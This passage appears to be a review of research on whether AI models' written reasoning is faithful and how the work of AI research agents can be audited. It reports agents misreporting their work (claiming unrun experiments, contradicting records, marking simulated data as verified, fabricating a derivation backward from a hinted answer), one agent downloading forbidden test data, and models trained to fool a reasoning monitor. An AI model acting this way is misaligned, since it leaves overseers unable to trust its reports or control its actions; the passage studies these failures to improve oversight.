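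The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote with it. With a hint from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence even though it never mentioned the professor.

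Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question, expecting that an incomplete account would sometimes include the missing hint. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But an auditor normally reads only one explanation, and a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each would be enough to produce that figure. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, sampling more explanations made almost no difference in the small models.

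Their judge for detecting mentions was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They reran some of the tests on explanations that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they call any notable amount of unfaithfulness a dangerous risk. Their standard requires an explanation to include all the causally important factors, though not every computation. A hint that changes the answer is surely one of those factors.

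Barez and colleagues also distinguish between leaving something out and making something up. A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it gives a partial account, which may still be useful. In a worse example, a model made up its explanation. Researchers added the hint "the answer is 4" to a trigonometry problem, and the model wrote out a derivation ending in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had started from the 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value, 0.8, that would produce it.

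Zaman and Srivastava's results mean that written reasoning can cause a model's answer and still conceal why the model reasoned that way. If a hint leads a model to think of three arguments for the wrong diagnosis, those arguments may well produce the answer, but a doctor who reads them won't learn that the hint prompted them. Both papers recommend combining the text with tests of cause and effect.

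Written reasoning deserves more trust when the model could not have reached the answer without it. In Filbry and colleagues' protein example, Gemma got the probabilities right only when it wrote out the calculation. But better answers do not prove that the content of the text mattered. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, also improved performance on some tasks, apparently by letting the model do more computation.

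### Splitting the work into steps

One response is to build the system so that its answer has to come from visible steps. Ought (2022), a machine learning lab, proposed this and called it supervising process instead of outcomes. Ought defines a process-based system as one built from tasks that people can understand, with direct supervision of each reasoning step. An outcome-based system is trained as a whole to produce good final results. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from the profits that followed its decisions, while a process-based one would learn from decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, judged in advance to be sensible.

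Ought gives two reasons for preferring process. It can be used where there are no outcomes to learn from, as in long-range forecasting or theoretical research. It should also keep a powerful system from learning to game the measure of success. Ought built Elicit, a research assistant that helps people review scientific literature, on this principle.

The strictest version for an audit gives each step only its stated inputs. In the drug case, one call to a language model could extract the registration number from each paper. Ordinary software would then compare the numbers and count the trials, and another call would receive only the results of each distinct trial. A professor's opinion quoted in the first paper could not affect that last call, because its input would not include the quotation. An auditor could also change one input and rerun every step after it.

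The links between steps are then faithful by construction, but each call to the model is still opaque. The design also loses any information that an early step fails to pass on, such as a warning in the paper that many patients had dropped out. Young cites some evidence that decomposition helps. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that models gave more faithful reasoning when they broke a question into smaller ones before answering.

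OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes a different technique with a similar name, in which OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to score each step of a maths solution instead of only the final answer. The scores became much more reliable, though OpenAI said it did not know how far this would hold outside maths. Such training rewards correct steps, but a correct step may have played no part in reaching the answer.

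### Checking the reasons against internal activity

Training a model to write better explanations can make them misleading. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers rewarded models for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still carrying out harmful strategies. This is a reason to compare the text with the activity inside the network, as researchers did for the trigonometry problem.

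Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens, a method that translates activity partway through a network into the words it most resembles. In explanations that never mentioned the Stanford professor, they still found words related to the hint inside the model, often just as the model began a new numbered step or wrote "however". This suggests that the hint was active while the model composed its reasons, but it doesn't show that the hint changed them, so the researchers also measured the indirect effect.

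Researchers can get stronger evidence by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another, or switching part of it off, and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that it chose a diagnosis because of a heart defect. If that is true, suppressing the activity that represents the defect should make the model less likely to give that diagnosis.

Barez and colleagues warn that such an intervention may disturb more than its target, because models spread each computation across many components. A model may also have a backup route to the same answer, so an intervention, like deleting one clue, can miss a real cause. Methods that trace individual pathways often become impractical on large models. Methods that need less computation, including tools that describe internal activity in words, give coarser results or show only that two things occur together.

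These methods also need access to the model's internal workings, which companies rarely give to outsiders. An independent auditor of a commercial medical model will usually have to test the model by planting hints and altering the evidence it is given.

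## Do AI research agents change their minds when results go against them?

When a measurement doesn't fit a research agent's hypothesis, the agent should revise the hypothesis or explain why the measurement doesn't count. Several studies from 2026 examined how often agents do either, and found that many kept a wrong conclusion even though they had the evidence to correct it.

### The logs of AI scientists

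Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In four of these, such as molecular simulation, the agent carries out a known method. In a fifth, it plans how to synthesise a molecule. In the other three, it has to find something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra (the problem DENDRAL worked on), the ions in a solution, or the layout of an electrical circuit. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

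The researchers then studied the reasoning in a sample of about 626 logs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked the steps that depended on one another. Software searched the resulting graphs for patterns:

| Pattern | Share of logs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent collected evidence and did not use it | 68% |
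| The agent stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| The agent revised a hypothesis after evidence against it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one log, Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 possible structures for an unknown compound. The right one was on the list, but the agent ignored it and guessed other structures one at a time. In another, it proposed a structure whose simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. It wrote that the compound could not have this structure, then submitted it anyway, saying that simulations can have errors.

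Agents also had trouble recovering from wrong turns. When they started near the end of an earlier failed run, their success rate on the spectra and ion tasks fell to 12% or less. In the ion task, part of that drop may have occurred because the failed run had already used up some of the limited sample.

### What the percentages count

A log counts towards the 68% if it leaves even one result unused. The labelling rules also counted even routine tool outputs as evidence. That may explain why the rate was higher for known procedures (82%) than for tasks that involved finding something hidden (60%). It may also explain why Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used tools most, left evidence unused in 81% of its logs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

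The model that labelled the logs was told to omit any link it was unsure of, and a missing link makes evidence look ignored. Experts agreed with 95.7% of its labels in 25 logs, but they were rating labels the model had already made, which is a poor way to find missing ones. The labeller was also one of the models under test.

The 71% is not a failure rate either, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. An agent that changes its mind without recording it also looks the same as one that never does. The paper's figures conflict too. In an appendix table, revision after contrary evidence appears in 41% of logs for Sonnet 4.5, 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, but the text of the same appendix gives 4% for Sonnet and 1% for GPT-4o.

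The individual logs are therefore more convincing than the rates. All three models were also well behind the best available by late 2026, and if the table is right, the strongest of the three revised its beliefs most often.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found similar behaviour in failed runs outside science. In 68 of these runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of the 68, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, a checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents often responded to trouble by making a new plan while keeping the belief that had caused it, an error that Doyle's truth maintenance system was designed to prevent. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't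 show how often agents catch their mistakes in time.

### Is the model or the harness to blame?

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determines whether an agent succeeds. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from a separate set of questions, then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from those abilities, the task, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the domain and difficulty of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. The researchers conclude that better harnesses alone cannot repair the faults in agents' reasoning, and that developers will have to train models to reason better.

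That conclusion goes further than the numbers, which measure success at the task rather than changes of belief. A factor's share of the variation also depends on how much the researchers varied it, and their two harnesses differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests for tools. Neither kept a list of hypotheses or required the model to update them, and the researchers say more elaborate designs were outside their scope. The 1.5% shows that two similar harnesses gave similar results. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent whose harness required belief updates made them explicitly, while an agent that only planned its work never did.

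### Taking the evidence away

A more direct test is to change the data and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one version of the data that lacked the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence favoured a different answer. They checked by calculation that each edit had worked. A third version, which only shuffled and renamed things, changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

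One question was which gene marks the cells that line blood vessels in a tendon, and the correct answer was PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li then swapped PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, which marks a different kind of cell. Opus kept PECAM1 in all three runs, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to PAX7 in all three.

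| Model | Right with the original data | Right with no data | Said withdrawn data could not support an answer | Followed reversed data | Right, and responded to both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
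| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |

In 35% of runs across the Claude models, agents said the withdrawn data were not enough to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. The multiple-choice format was partly responsible. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", credit for the old answer fell by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on the original data.

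Keeping the original answer after a reversal can be reasonable. A biologist who saw PAX7 active in blood vessel cells would suspect a mislabelled file before giving up a well-established fact, and under Bayes' rule, a strong prior can outweigh one odd dataset. The more serious fault is that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would think the data had confirmed it.

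Each agent also had to state, in a separate output field, whether the data supported its answer. After a reversal, only 13% of runs that kept the old answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that switched. An auditor could have seen from this field, but not from the answer alone, that the data might not support the answer.

Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, and the share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes had probably been overriding it. An agent that remembered drug D as effective might likewise keep recommending it after the trial was retracted.

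These models are recent, and the more knowledgeable ones were not more responsive. Haiku, the least accurate model, scored best in the last column. Part of its lead came from answers that changed after a withdrawal but did not mention the missing evidence. The set of questions is also too small to rank the models.

### Working out what each explanation predicts

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated organisms in which every name was invented, so prior knowledge can't explain the agents' failures. Each organism had 20 genes, three external signals, three measurable traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes and seeing how the traits changed. It then had to name the fault before trying to restore the organism to health.

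The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.5, none of which is now among the strongest. All were better at repair than at diagnosis. Opus and Sonnet both repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but scored only 55% and 35% on diagnosis. An agent can repair an organism without diagnosing it correctly by adjusting a gene further down the chain, much as a drug can relieve a symptom without treating the disease.

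The researchers looked for where diagnosis failed. A given model did no better when it ran more experiments, and agents usually gathered relevant evidence. In 43 of the 60 organisms analysed, the symptoms fitted at least one fault besides the real one that an available experiment could rule out. Agents ran such an experiment before committing to a diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these organisms, typically with 16 more experiments still to come, yet they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

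Gogleva and colleagues then gave all seven models the records of real sessions, nearly all by Opus, with varying amounts of help:

| What the model received | Right answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicts | 97% to 100% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88% to 100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51% to 74% |
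| The full record only | 37% to 77% |

Accuracy fell sharply in the third row, where guessing between the two faults would be right half the time. The models could find a decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, but only if they were told which results to expect from each fault. In Bayesian terms, they lacked the likelihoods, which Filbry and colleagues' protein game supplied in the prompt. All seven models also switched hypotheses at least 94% of the time when a single result contradicted the hypothesis they had been given, so the drop in accuracy was not simply due to a reluctance to change hypotheses.

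This is the most specific diagnosis in these studies, but there are reasons not to treat it as settled. Replies in the full-record tests were limited to 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), which leaves little room to work through a network of 20 genes, and the models could not run code. The predictions in the second row came from researchers who knew the whole network, so they gave the models new information as well as saving them a step. *LUCA* (2026), which describes the simulated world, says that some poor results may occur because the experiments do not determine the answer. Qwen also named the fault without help 77% of the time but picked it from a pair only 53% of the time, which is hard to explain if the missing step is the whole problem.

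Agents correctly diagnosed the faulty gene or signal 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered it, compared with 4% when they had changed it in only one direction. But they may have tested it more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

The models also drew conclusions from uninformative results. When the predicted outcomes for two faults were almost the same, the models correctly called the result undecided only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they tended to choose the fault whose predicted outcome was slightly closer to the result. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models choosing a series of experiments changed their beliefs more than a rational agent would. Telling agents to revise their beliefs more readily could therefore make some of them worse.

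### Checking their own work on open problems

In real research nobody has an answer key, so the agent must judge for itself whether its results are good enough. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then each wrote 15 papers. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its work, up to five times.

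None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy. Ninety papers did not match their code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 reported work that the agent had not done.

The researchers read 64 of the logs to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments and gave it the same incomplete schedule, so the program reported that all 41 scheduled runs were complete. The agent relied on that report in its later reviews.

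In 34 logs the agent recognised that it had missed a goal and did not go back. GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method did worse than the existing method on all three materials it had set aside for a further test. After many attempts to improve its method, it wrote a paper reporting the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the scientist had asked for a method that worked. For an auditor, this failure is much less serious than Fable's mistake, because the agent accepted the result and reported it.

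The newest models did much better on honesty and accuracy:

| Agent | Papers that passed the check, out of 15 | Individual items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own score should be treated with some caution. The original scientists judged whether papers by three of the other agents had met their goals, and all 41 of their judgements matched Astra's, but this comparison included none of Astra's own papers. The rise from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to Astra favouring itself, since a rival company makes both models. But the check compares a paper with its code and records, so an agent could pass it while honestly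 reporting a hypothesis that it should have dropped much earlier.

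## What changes when an agent must keep an explicit record?

Ríos-García and colleagues had to reconstruct agents' hypotheses and updates from free-text logs. An agent could instead record each hypothesis, result and change of belief in a fixed format as it works. In 2026 several teams built harnesses that require such records, and some tested what an auditor could learn from the records.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

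Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo proposed the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP) in July 2026, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. HEP is a harness that stores a research agent's hypotheses in a registry outside the model. The agent runs experiments as usual, but it has seven tools for changing or reading the registry:

| Tool | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
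| Propose | Enters a hypothesis, an observation that would test it, a starting probability and the reason for that probability |
| Attach evidence | Adds one result, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and gives a new probability with a reason |
| Change state | Moves a hypothesis to another stage, such as "under test" or "refuted" |
| Refine | Creates a new version of a hypothesis and keeps the old one |
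| Merge | Combines several hypotheses about the same question |
| List | Shows the competing hypotheses with their current probabilities |
| Get | Shows the full history of one hypothesis |

The registry is append-only, so the tools can add events but cannot edit or delete them. Each event carries its author's name and a code calculated from the event before it, so an altered event would no longer match the codes that follow. The software works out a hypothesis's current probability by replaying its events from the start.

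A hypothesis begins as "proposed", moves to "under test", and should end as "supported", "refuted" or "dormant". A hypothesis is dormant if the agent cannot test it further or has absorbed it into a merged one. The software allows "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is at most 0.2.

Evidence has to pass a check before it can change a probability. For a calculation or an analysis, the agent must certify that the set-up was adequate and the result is valid. If it doesn't, the result stays in the log, labelled "insufficient", and the probability doesn't change. The agent also cannot refine or merge a hypothesis until that hypothesis has a verdict or at least one piece of evidence, so it can't build one untested guess on another.

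### One hypothesis from proposal to refutation

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried HEP on three questions about crystals. One was about double perovskites, compounds in which two different metals share similar positions in the crystal. The metals may alternate regularly, form layers or columns, or mix at random. The agent had to find which arrangement a particular machine-learned model of atomic energies predicts to be most stable for each compound, and explain the pattern.

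One of the agent's hypotheses, taken from textbook chemistry, was that the pattern depends on whether the two metals' electrons are compatible in how they pair up and distort the atoms around them. The agent initially gave this a probability of 0.50. The evidence it attached lowered the probability to 0.14, so it could mark the hypothesis as refuted. It then used the data to refine the idea into a related hypothesis about how readily the two metals exchange and share electrons, but the probability of that one fell from 0.58 to 0.18. After this second refutation, the agent turned to the other metal in the compound. Its final rule, to which it gave a probability of 0.96, included exceptions based on that metal.

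An auditor can do more with this history than with the final numbers alone. A fall from 0.50 to 0.14 implies a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 6, meaning that the results were about six times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. The agent never stated that ratio, but the log gives the probability before and after each result, so an auditor can calculate the ratio for any result and judge whether the result was strong enough evidence to justify it.

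### A planning agent and weaker models

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the HEP agent with one that makes a plan, carries it out and then replans. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same simulation tools, with three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on belief updates. The HEP agent updated its beliefs immediately after 78% of the steps that recorded evidence.

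Part of this contrast follows from the design. The analysis counted an update whenever the evidence tool changed a probability, but the planning agent did not have that tool and could only have expressed an update in its ordinary text. The HEP agent was also prompted to handle hypotheses with discipline, and the experiment does not show whether the prompt alone would have been enough. More importantly, Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions. The result shows that an agent given the tools and instructions will keep the record, but not that keeping it leads to better answers.

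Weaker models made less use of the protocol. The table gives averages over three runs on one of the other crystal questions:

| Model | Hypotheses per run | Generations of refined or merged hypotheses | Hypotheses left without a final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | None in two runs, all in the third |

In its third run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis. Harnesses explained only 1.5% of the variation in success in Ríos-García and colleagues' study, and Takahara and Mizoguchi agree that a protocol can't replace a capable model. They think the harness determines whether anyone can inspect the reasoning, while the quality of that reasoning depends on the model.

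### What HEP leaves to the agent's judgement

The agent states the probabilities itself, since HEP does not calculate them, and it also certifies its own evidence. In the invented drug trial, it might enter H at 0.2 and raise it to 0.5 after the first paper. If it then mistook the second paper for a new trial, it would raise H to 0.8, just enough for a verdict of "supported". The log would be complete and every step would comply with the rules. An auditor could see two papers entered as two pieces of evidence, but only someone who knew that both papers reported the same trial would see the mistake.

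The retraction would be harder to handle. The agent could attach the notice as evidence against H, but the paper treats a verdict as final and describes no procedure for reopening one. The registry would show which later hypotheses the agent had refined from H, and an auditor could follow those links by hand. Unlike Doyle's truth maintenance system, HEP has no rule that automatically lowers belief in those hypotheses.

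High starting probabilities are another concern. Across the three questions, evidence moved some hypotheses from above 0.5 to below it and others the opposite way. But no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned, and all ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested its favourites severely enough. The record cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not include severe tests that the agent never thought of.

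Merged hypotheses deserve particular suspicion. Their starting probability averaged 0.81, already above the threshold for "supported". A merged hypothesis that asserts everything its parents did cannot be more probable than the least probable parent, but HEP does not enforce this limit.

Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's certification with automatic checks where possible, or adding an independent auditor agent. *EvoBelief* (2026) keeps a similar append-only ledger and already uses a fixed rule to exclude results that reflect a fault in the harness, such as an interface error or a lost connection. It also requires each change in a hypothesis's state to cite the ledger entries that caused it.

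### XCIENTIST and claim drift

XCIENTIST, a harness by Wang, Li and colleagues, is designed to show whether a finished claim still matches the papers, code and experiments behind it. In one project, an agent had to improve Graph WaveNet, a traffic forecasting model, by adding corrections to its predictions. The agent's first version replaced Graph WaveNet instead and did worse. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections. The project's history includes the first version's score, but the score isn't recorded as a test of the original idea.

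The harness uses an evidence graph of about 50,000 computer science papers. For each paper, a language model extracts the methods, limitations, datasets and comparisons, and links the main entries to exact quotations. The agent uses the graph to choose an idea, and then to decide what to compare the idea with.

The harness then turns the idea into a series of validation contracts, each listing what a stage must produce, which files it may change and what counts as finished. A worker agent does the job, and a separate validator compares the output with the contract and sends failures back for repair. A written progress report is not enough to pass. The code must also include a way to disable each component of the new method, so that experiments can test whether it helps. In the traffic project, disabling one filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, and the agent replaced it. The final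 model reduced the average error from 1.588 to 1.556.

A contract can still omit something important, as Claude Fable 5's schedule of experiments did in Lee and colleagues' study. XCIENTIST's separate validator would catch such an omission only if the contract listed the missing runs.

Wang and colleagues also define claim drift, the mismatch between a claim and its evidence, formally. Let *A*ₜ be the set of claims that the system accepts at stage *t*. For a claim *c*, let *B*ₜ(*c*) be the records behind it, and let *R*ₜ(*c*) be the relations that must hold between the claim and those records. Each relation *r* has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then

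*c* has drifted at stage *t* if *c* ∈ *A*ₜ and *r*(*c*, *B*ₜ(*c*)) = 0 for at least one *r* in *R*ₜ(*c*)

Three types of relation must hold: statements about earlier work match their sources, the method described is the one that ran, and conclusions do not go beyond the experiments. A negative result is not drift, and neither is a change of plan if the agent updates its claims to match.

The audit's main measure is broader than this definition. If *N* is the number of claims that need a given relation, *D* the number with a confirmed mismatch and *U* the number that the auditors could not verify, then

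audit claim drift rate = (*D* + *U*)/*N*

XCIENTIST had a lower rate than three other research systems for every relation in all three projects. The totals below combine each system's nine sets of counts. A claim that needs several relations can appear more than once.

| System | Records | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Mismatches after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) | 4 (1%) |
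| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) | 16 (14%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) | 23 (19%) |

Most of XCIENTIST's advantage in the first audit came from the unverifiable column. Confirmed mismatches were rare in every system, and EvoScientist had fewer than XCIENTIST in absolute terms.

For the wider search, GPT-6 Astra used the web to re-examine all 198 unverifiable records. It found support for 113 of the 172 from the other three systems and mismatches in 34. For XCIENTIST, it found support for 22 of the 26 and one mismatch. Most of the claims with poor records were therefore accurate, but a fair number were inaccurate.

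The team that built XCIENTIST also designed the audit, and the systems made different claims, so the comparison is not controlled. Human reviewers checked 20 of the audit's labels and kept only 14. In five of the other six cases, they found records the automated audit had missed. The study also cannot show whether the evidence graph, the contracts or some other part of the harness caused the difference.

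### Planting false claims in a report

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested auditing with errors they had planted themselves, because real claims come with no list of errors to check an audit against. Their system, also called DiscoveryAgent, works on one hypothesis per round, and a scientist can choose or rewrite the hypothesis between rounds. After every tool call, the harness saves the agents' conversations, the result and the report so far, and it keeps past versions of the code. An audit agent, a language model with access to these files, answers questions about them.

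Three systems had each built a program to classify variable stars and written a report on it. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each report and altered 25 of them to make the work look better, for example by changing a number or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections. GPT-5.6-Sol then judged every claim, and the researchers scored it with the F1 measure, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged claims that were false) with recall *R* (the share of false claims that it flagged):

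F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The score was 0.965 out of a maximum of 1 with DiscoveryAgent's records, compared with 0.268 with the report alone. Scores were also lower when the same auditor worked from the records of Kosmos, another automated research system, or of an ordinary coding agent.

The errors that the audits missed show why the layout of a record matters. The altered Kosmos report gave the share of data available in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary gave no figure and referred to another file. In the coding agent's report, a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to judge it had been deleted. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments.

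Half the claims in this test were false, presumably far more than in a typical report. With fewer false claims, the same rate of false alarms would give a lower precision. The planted errors also made the report disagree with the records, whereas a mistake in the analysis itself would appear in both. A later audit did find such a mistake in a genetics project, where DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as related if their names began with the same letters. It had grouped every gene starting with "CD", which made no biological sense.

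Queen and colleagues also asked eight machine-learning researchers to look for 36 errors planted in a paper that audit agents had generated from an earlier run. All eight had an hour, the paper and the code. Four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the other four.

The groups were small, and the second group was not allowed to use AI tools. The difference could come from having any AI assistant, rather than from DiscoveryAgent's records. A fairer comparison would have given the second group an ordinary coding agent. Even with help, the reviewers found only about a tenth of the errors in an hour. They also had to check the assistant's work. In one session it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper.

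The records proved most useful in an unplanned case. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for a protein task despite instructions not to, which would have made its score meaningless. An audit agent identified the round in which this happened. The researchers restored the checkpoint from the end of the fifth round, blocked the source of the data and restarted the run. Restoring a checkpoint is a cruder repair than withdrawing a belief in Doyle's system, because it also discards later work unrelated to the error. But it doesn't need a list of dependencies, which would be hard to complete for an agent that writes its own code.

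### Keeping the interpretations that turned out wrong

Scientists may also want to know why the current reading of the evidence replaced an earlier one. Aleksei Safonov, an independent software developer, is building tools for this, which he describes in a Manifund funding request, *Auditable Scientific Reasoning for AI*. One component, Kairos, records each claim along with the evidence still needed to support a stronger version. LiminalDB stores every state of the reasoning so that someone can replay it. RINSE adds new interpretations and links them to the old ones without deleting anything. After the retraction of the drug trial, for example, a reader would see both the original conclusion about drug D and the entry that replaced it.

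The one case study concerns archaic introgression, the passing of genes from extinct human groups into modern humans through interbreeding. A study may find that a stretch of DNA inherited this way is associated with a trait. Kairos keeps that claim but blocks the stronger claim that the DNA spread because it was useful. To unblock it, someone must supply evidence for each missing link, from effects on molecules and cells to effects on the body and on survival or reproduction.

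Safonov says that a prototype of the whole loop works and that the code is public. He had asked researchers for feedback but reported no independent evaluation. He was seeking $15,000, and the project had raised no outside money in the previous 12 months. He lists likely problems, including that the method may take too much manual preparation and that researchers may find ordinary version control good enough. The second objection is hard to answer without a test. Version control already keeps every earlier draft of a conclusion, so the project would have to show that readers gain something from the explicit list of missing links.

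### Recording the choices that AI shaped

Harnesses can log what an agent does, but many scientists ask a chatbot for advice and do the work themselves. Journals usually handle this with a disclosure statement. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, for example, now requires authors to state which AI tools they used and for what tasks (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*).

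This leaves out the advice itself. Suppose a chatbot suggested excluding patients who stopped taking drug D early, and the researchers agreed. They could truthfully disclose that they had used it for data analysis without telling readers that it had influenced which patients were included. Trattner (2026) makes this criticism of journals in the *PLOS Biology* article *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*. He calls for a short record, kept during the work, that would let others check the choices that AI influenced. He is especially concerned with systems that help researchers decide what to study, a choice that readers can seldom reconstruct from the finished paper.

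Two reviews of published work suggest that disclosing AI use does not ensure that a paper records how the work was done. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a survey of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers that disclose AI use do not reliably share their code or data, even when they name the tool and its purpose.

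Asking for more detail could lead researchers to hide their use of AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) argues that demanding and vague disclosure rules have already had this effect, and that journals should focus on holding authors accountable for their work. A sensible compromise is to ask for less detail when the stakes are lower. *Disclosure is not documentation* considers a brief statement enough for correcting grammar, and reserves a structured record for uses that affect the substance of the research. It also matters that researchers keep the record during the work, as Trattner asks, because a list of decisions reconstructed at submission has the same weaknesses as a machine's after-the-fact explanation.

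### What the records cost

Records take the least extra work when software writes them automatically, as it does with DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints. Other records require more from the agent. XCIENTIST has to run a separate experiment for every component of a new method, and its validators have to inspect each stage. Queen and colleagues say that their system may be too expensive for some scientists, and the expense also kept them from testing its parts one by one. None of these studies compares the cost of a project with and without its records, so it is hard to tell how much of the expense comes from auditability.

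Reading the record also takes time. Queen and colleagues say the alternative to audit agents is to manually review millions of lines of logs and code, which no scientist will do before every decision. But an auditor who relies on a language model to search the record must decide how far to trust that model. Exact references to files and results keep this manageable because the auditor can open the few that matter.

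### Could an agent fill in the forms without reasoning by them?

An agent could reach a conclusion in its own way and then enter whatever numbers the record requires. HEP's thresholds might encourage this, because an agent needs a probability of 0.2 or less to mark a hypothesis as refuted and chooses that probability itself. The three refuted hypotheses for which the paper quotes a final figure ended at 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18. The figures could be this close to the threshold because an agent has little reason to keep testing a hypothesis once it can mark it as refuted, or because the agent picked numbers to get past the threshold. Some of MYCIN's rule writers did something similar to the latter with that program's 0.2 cut-off.

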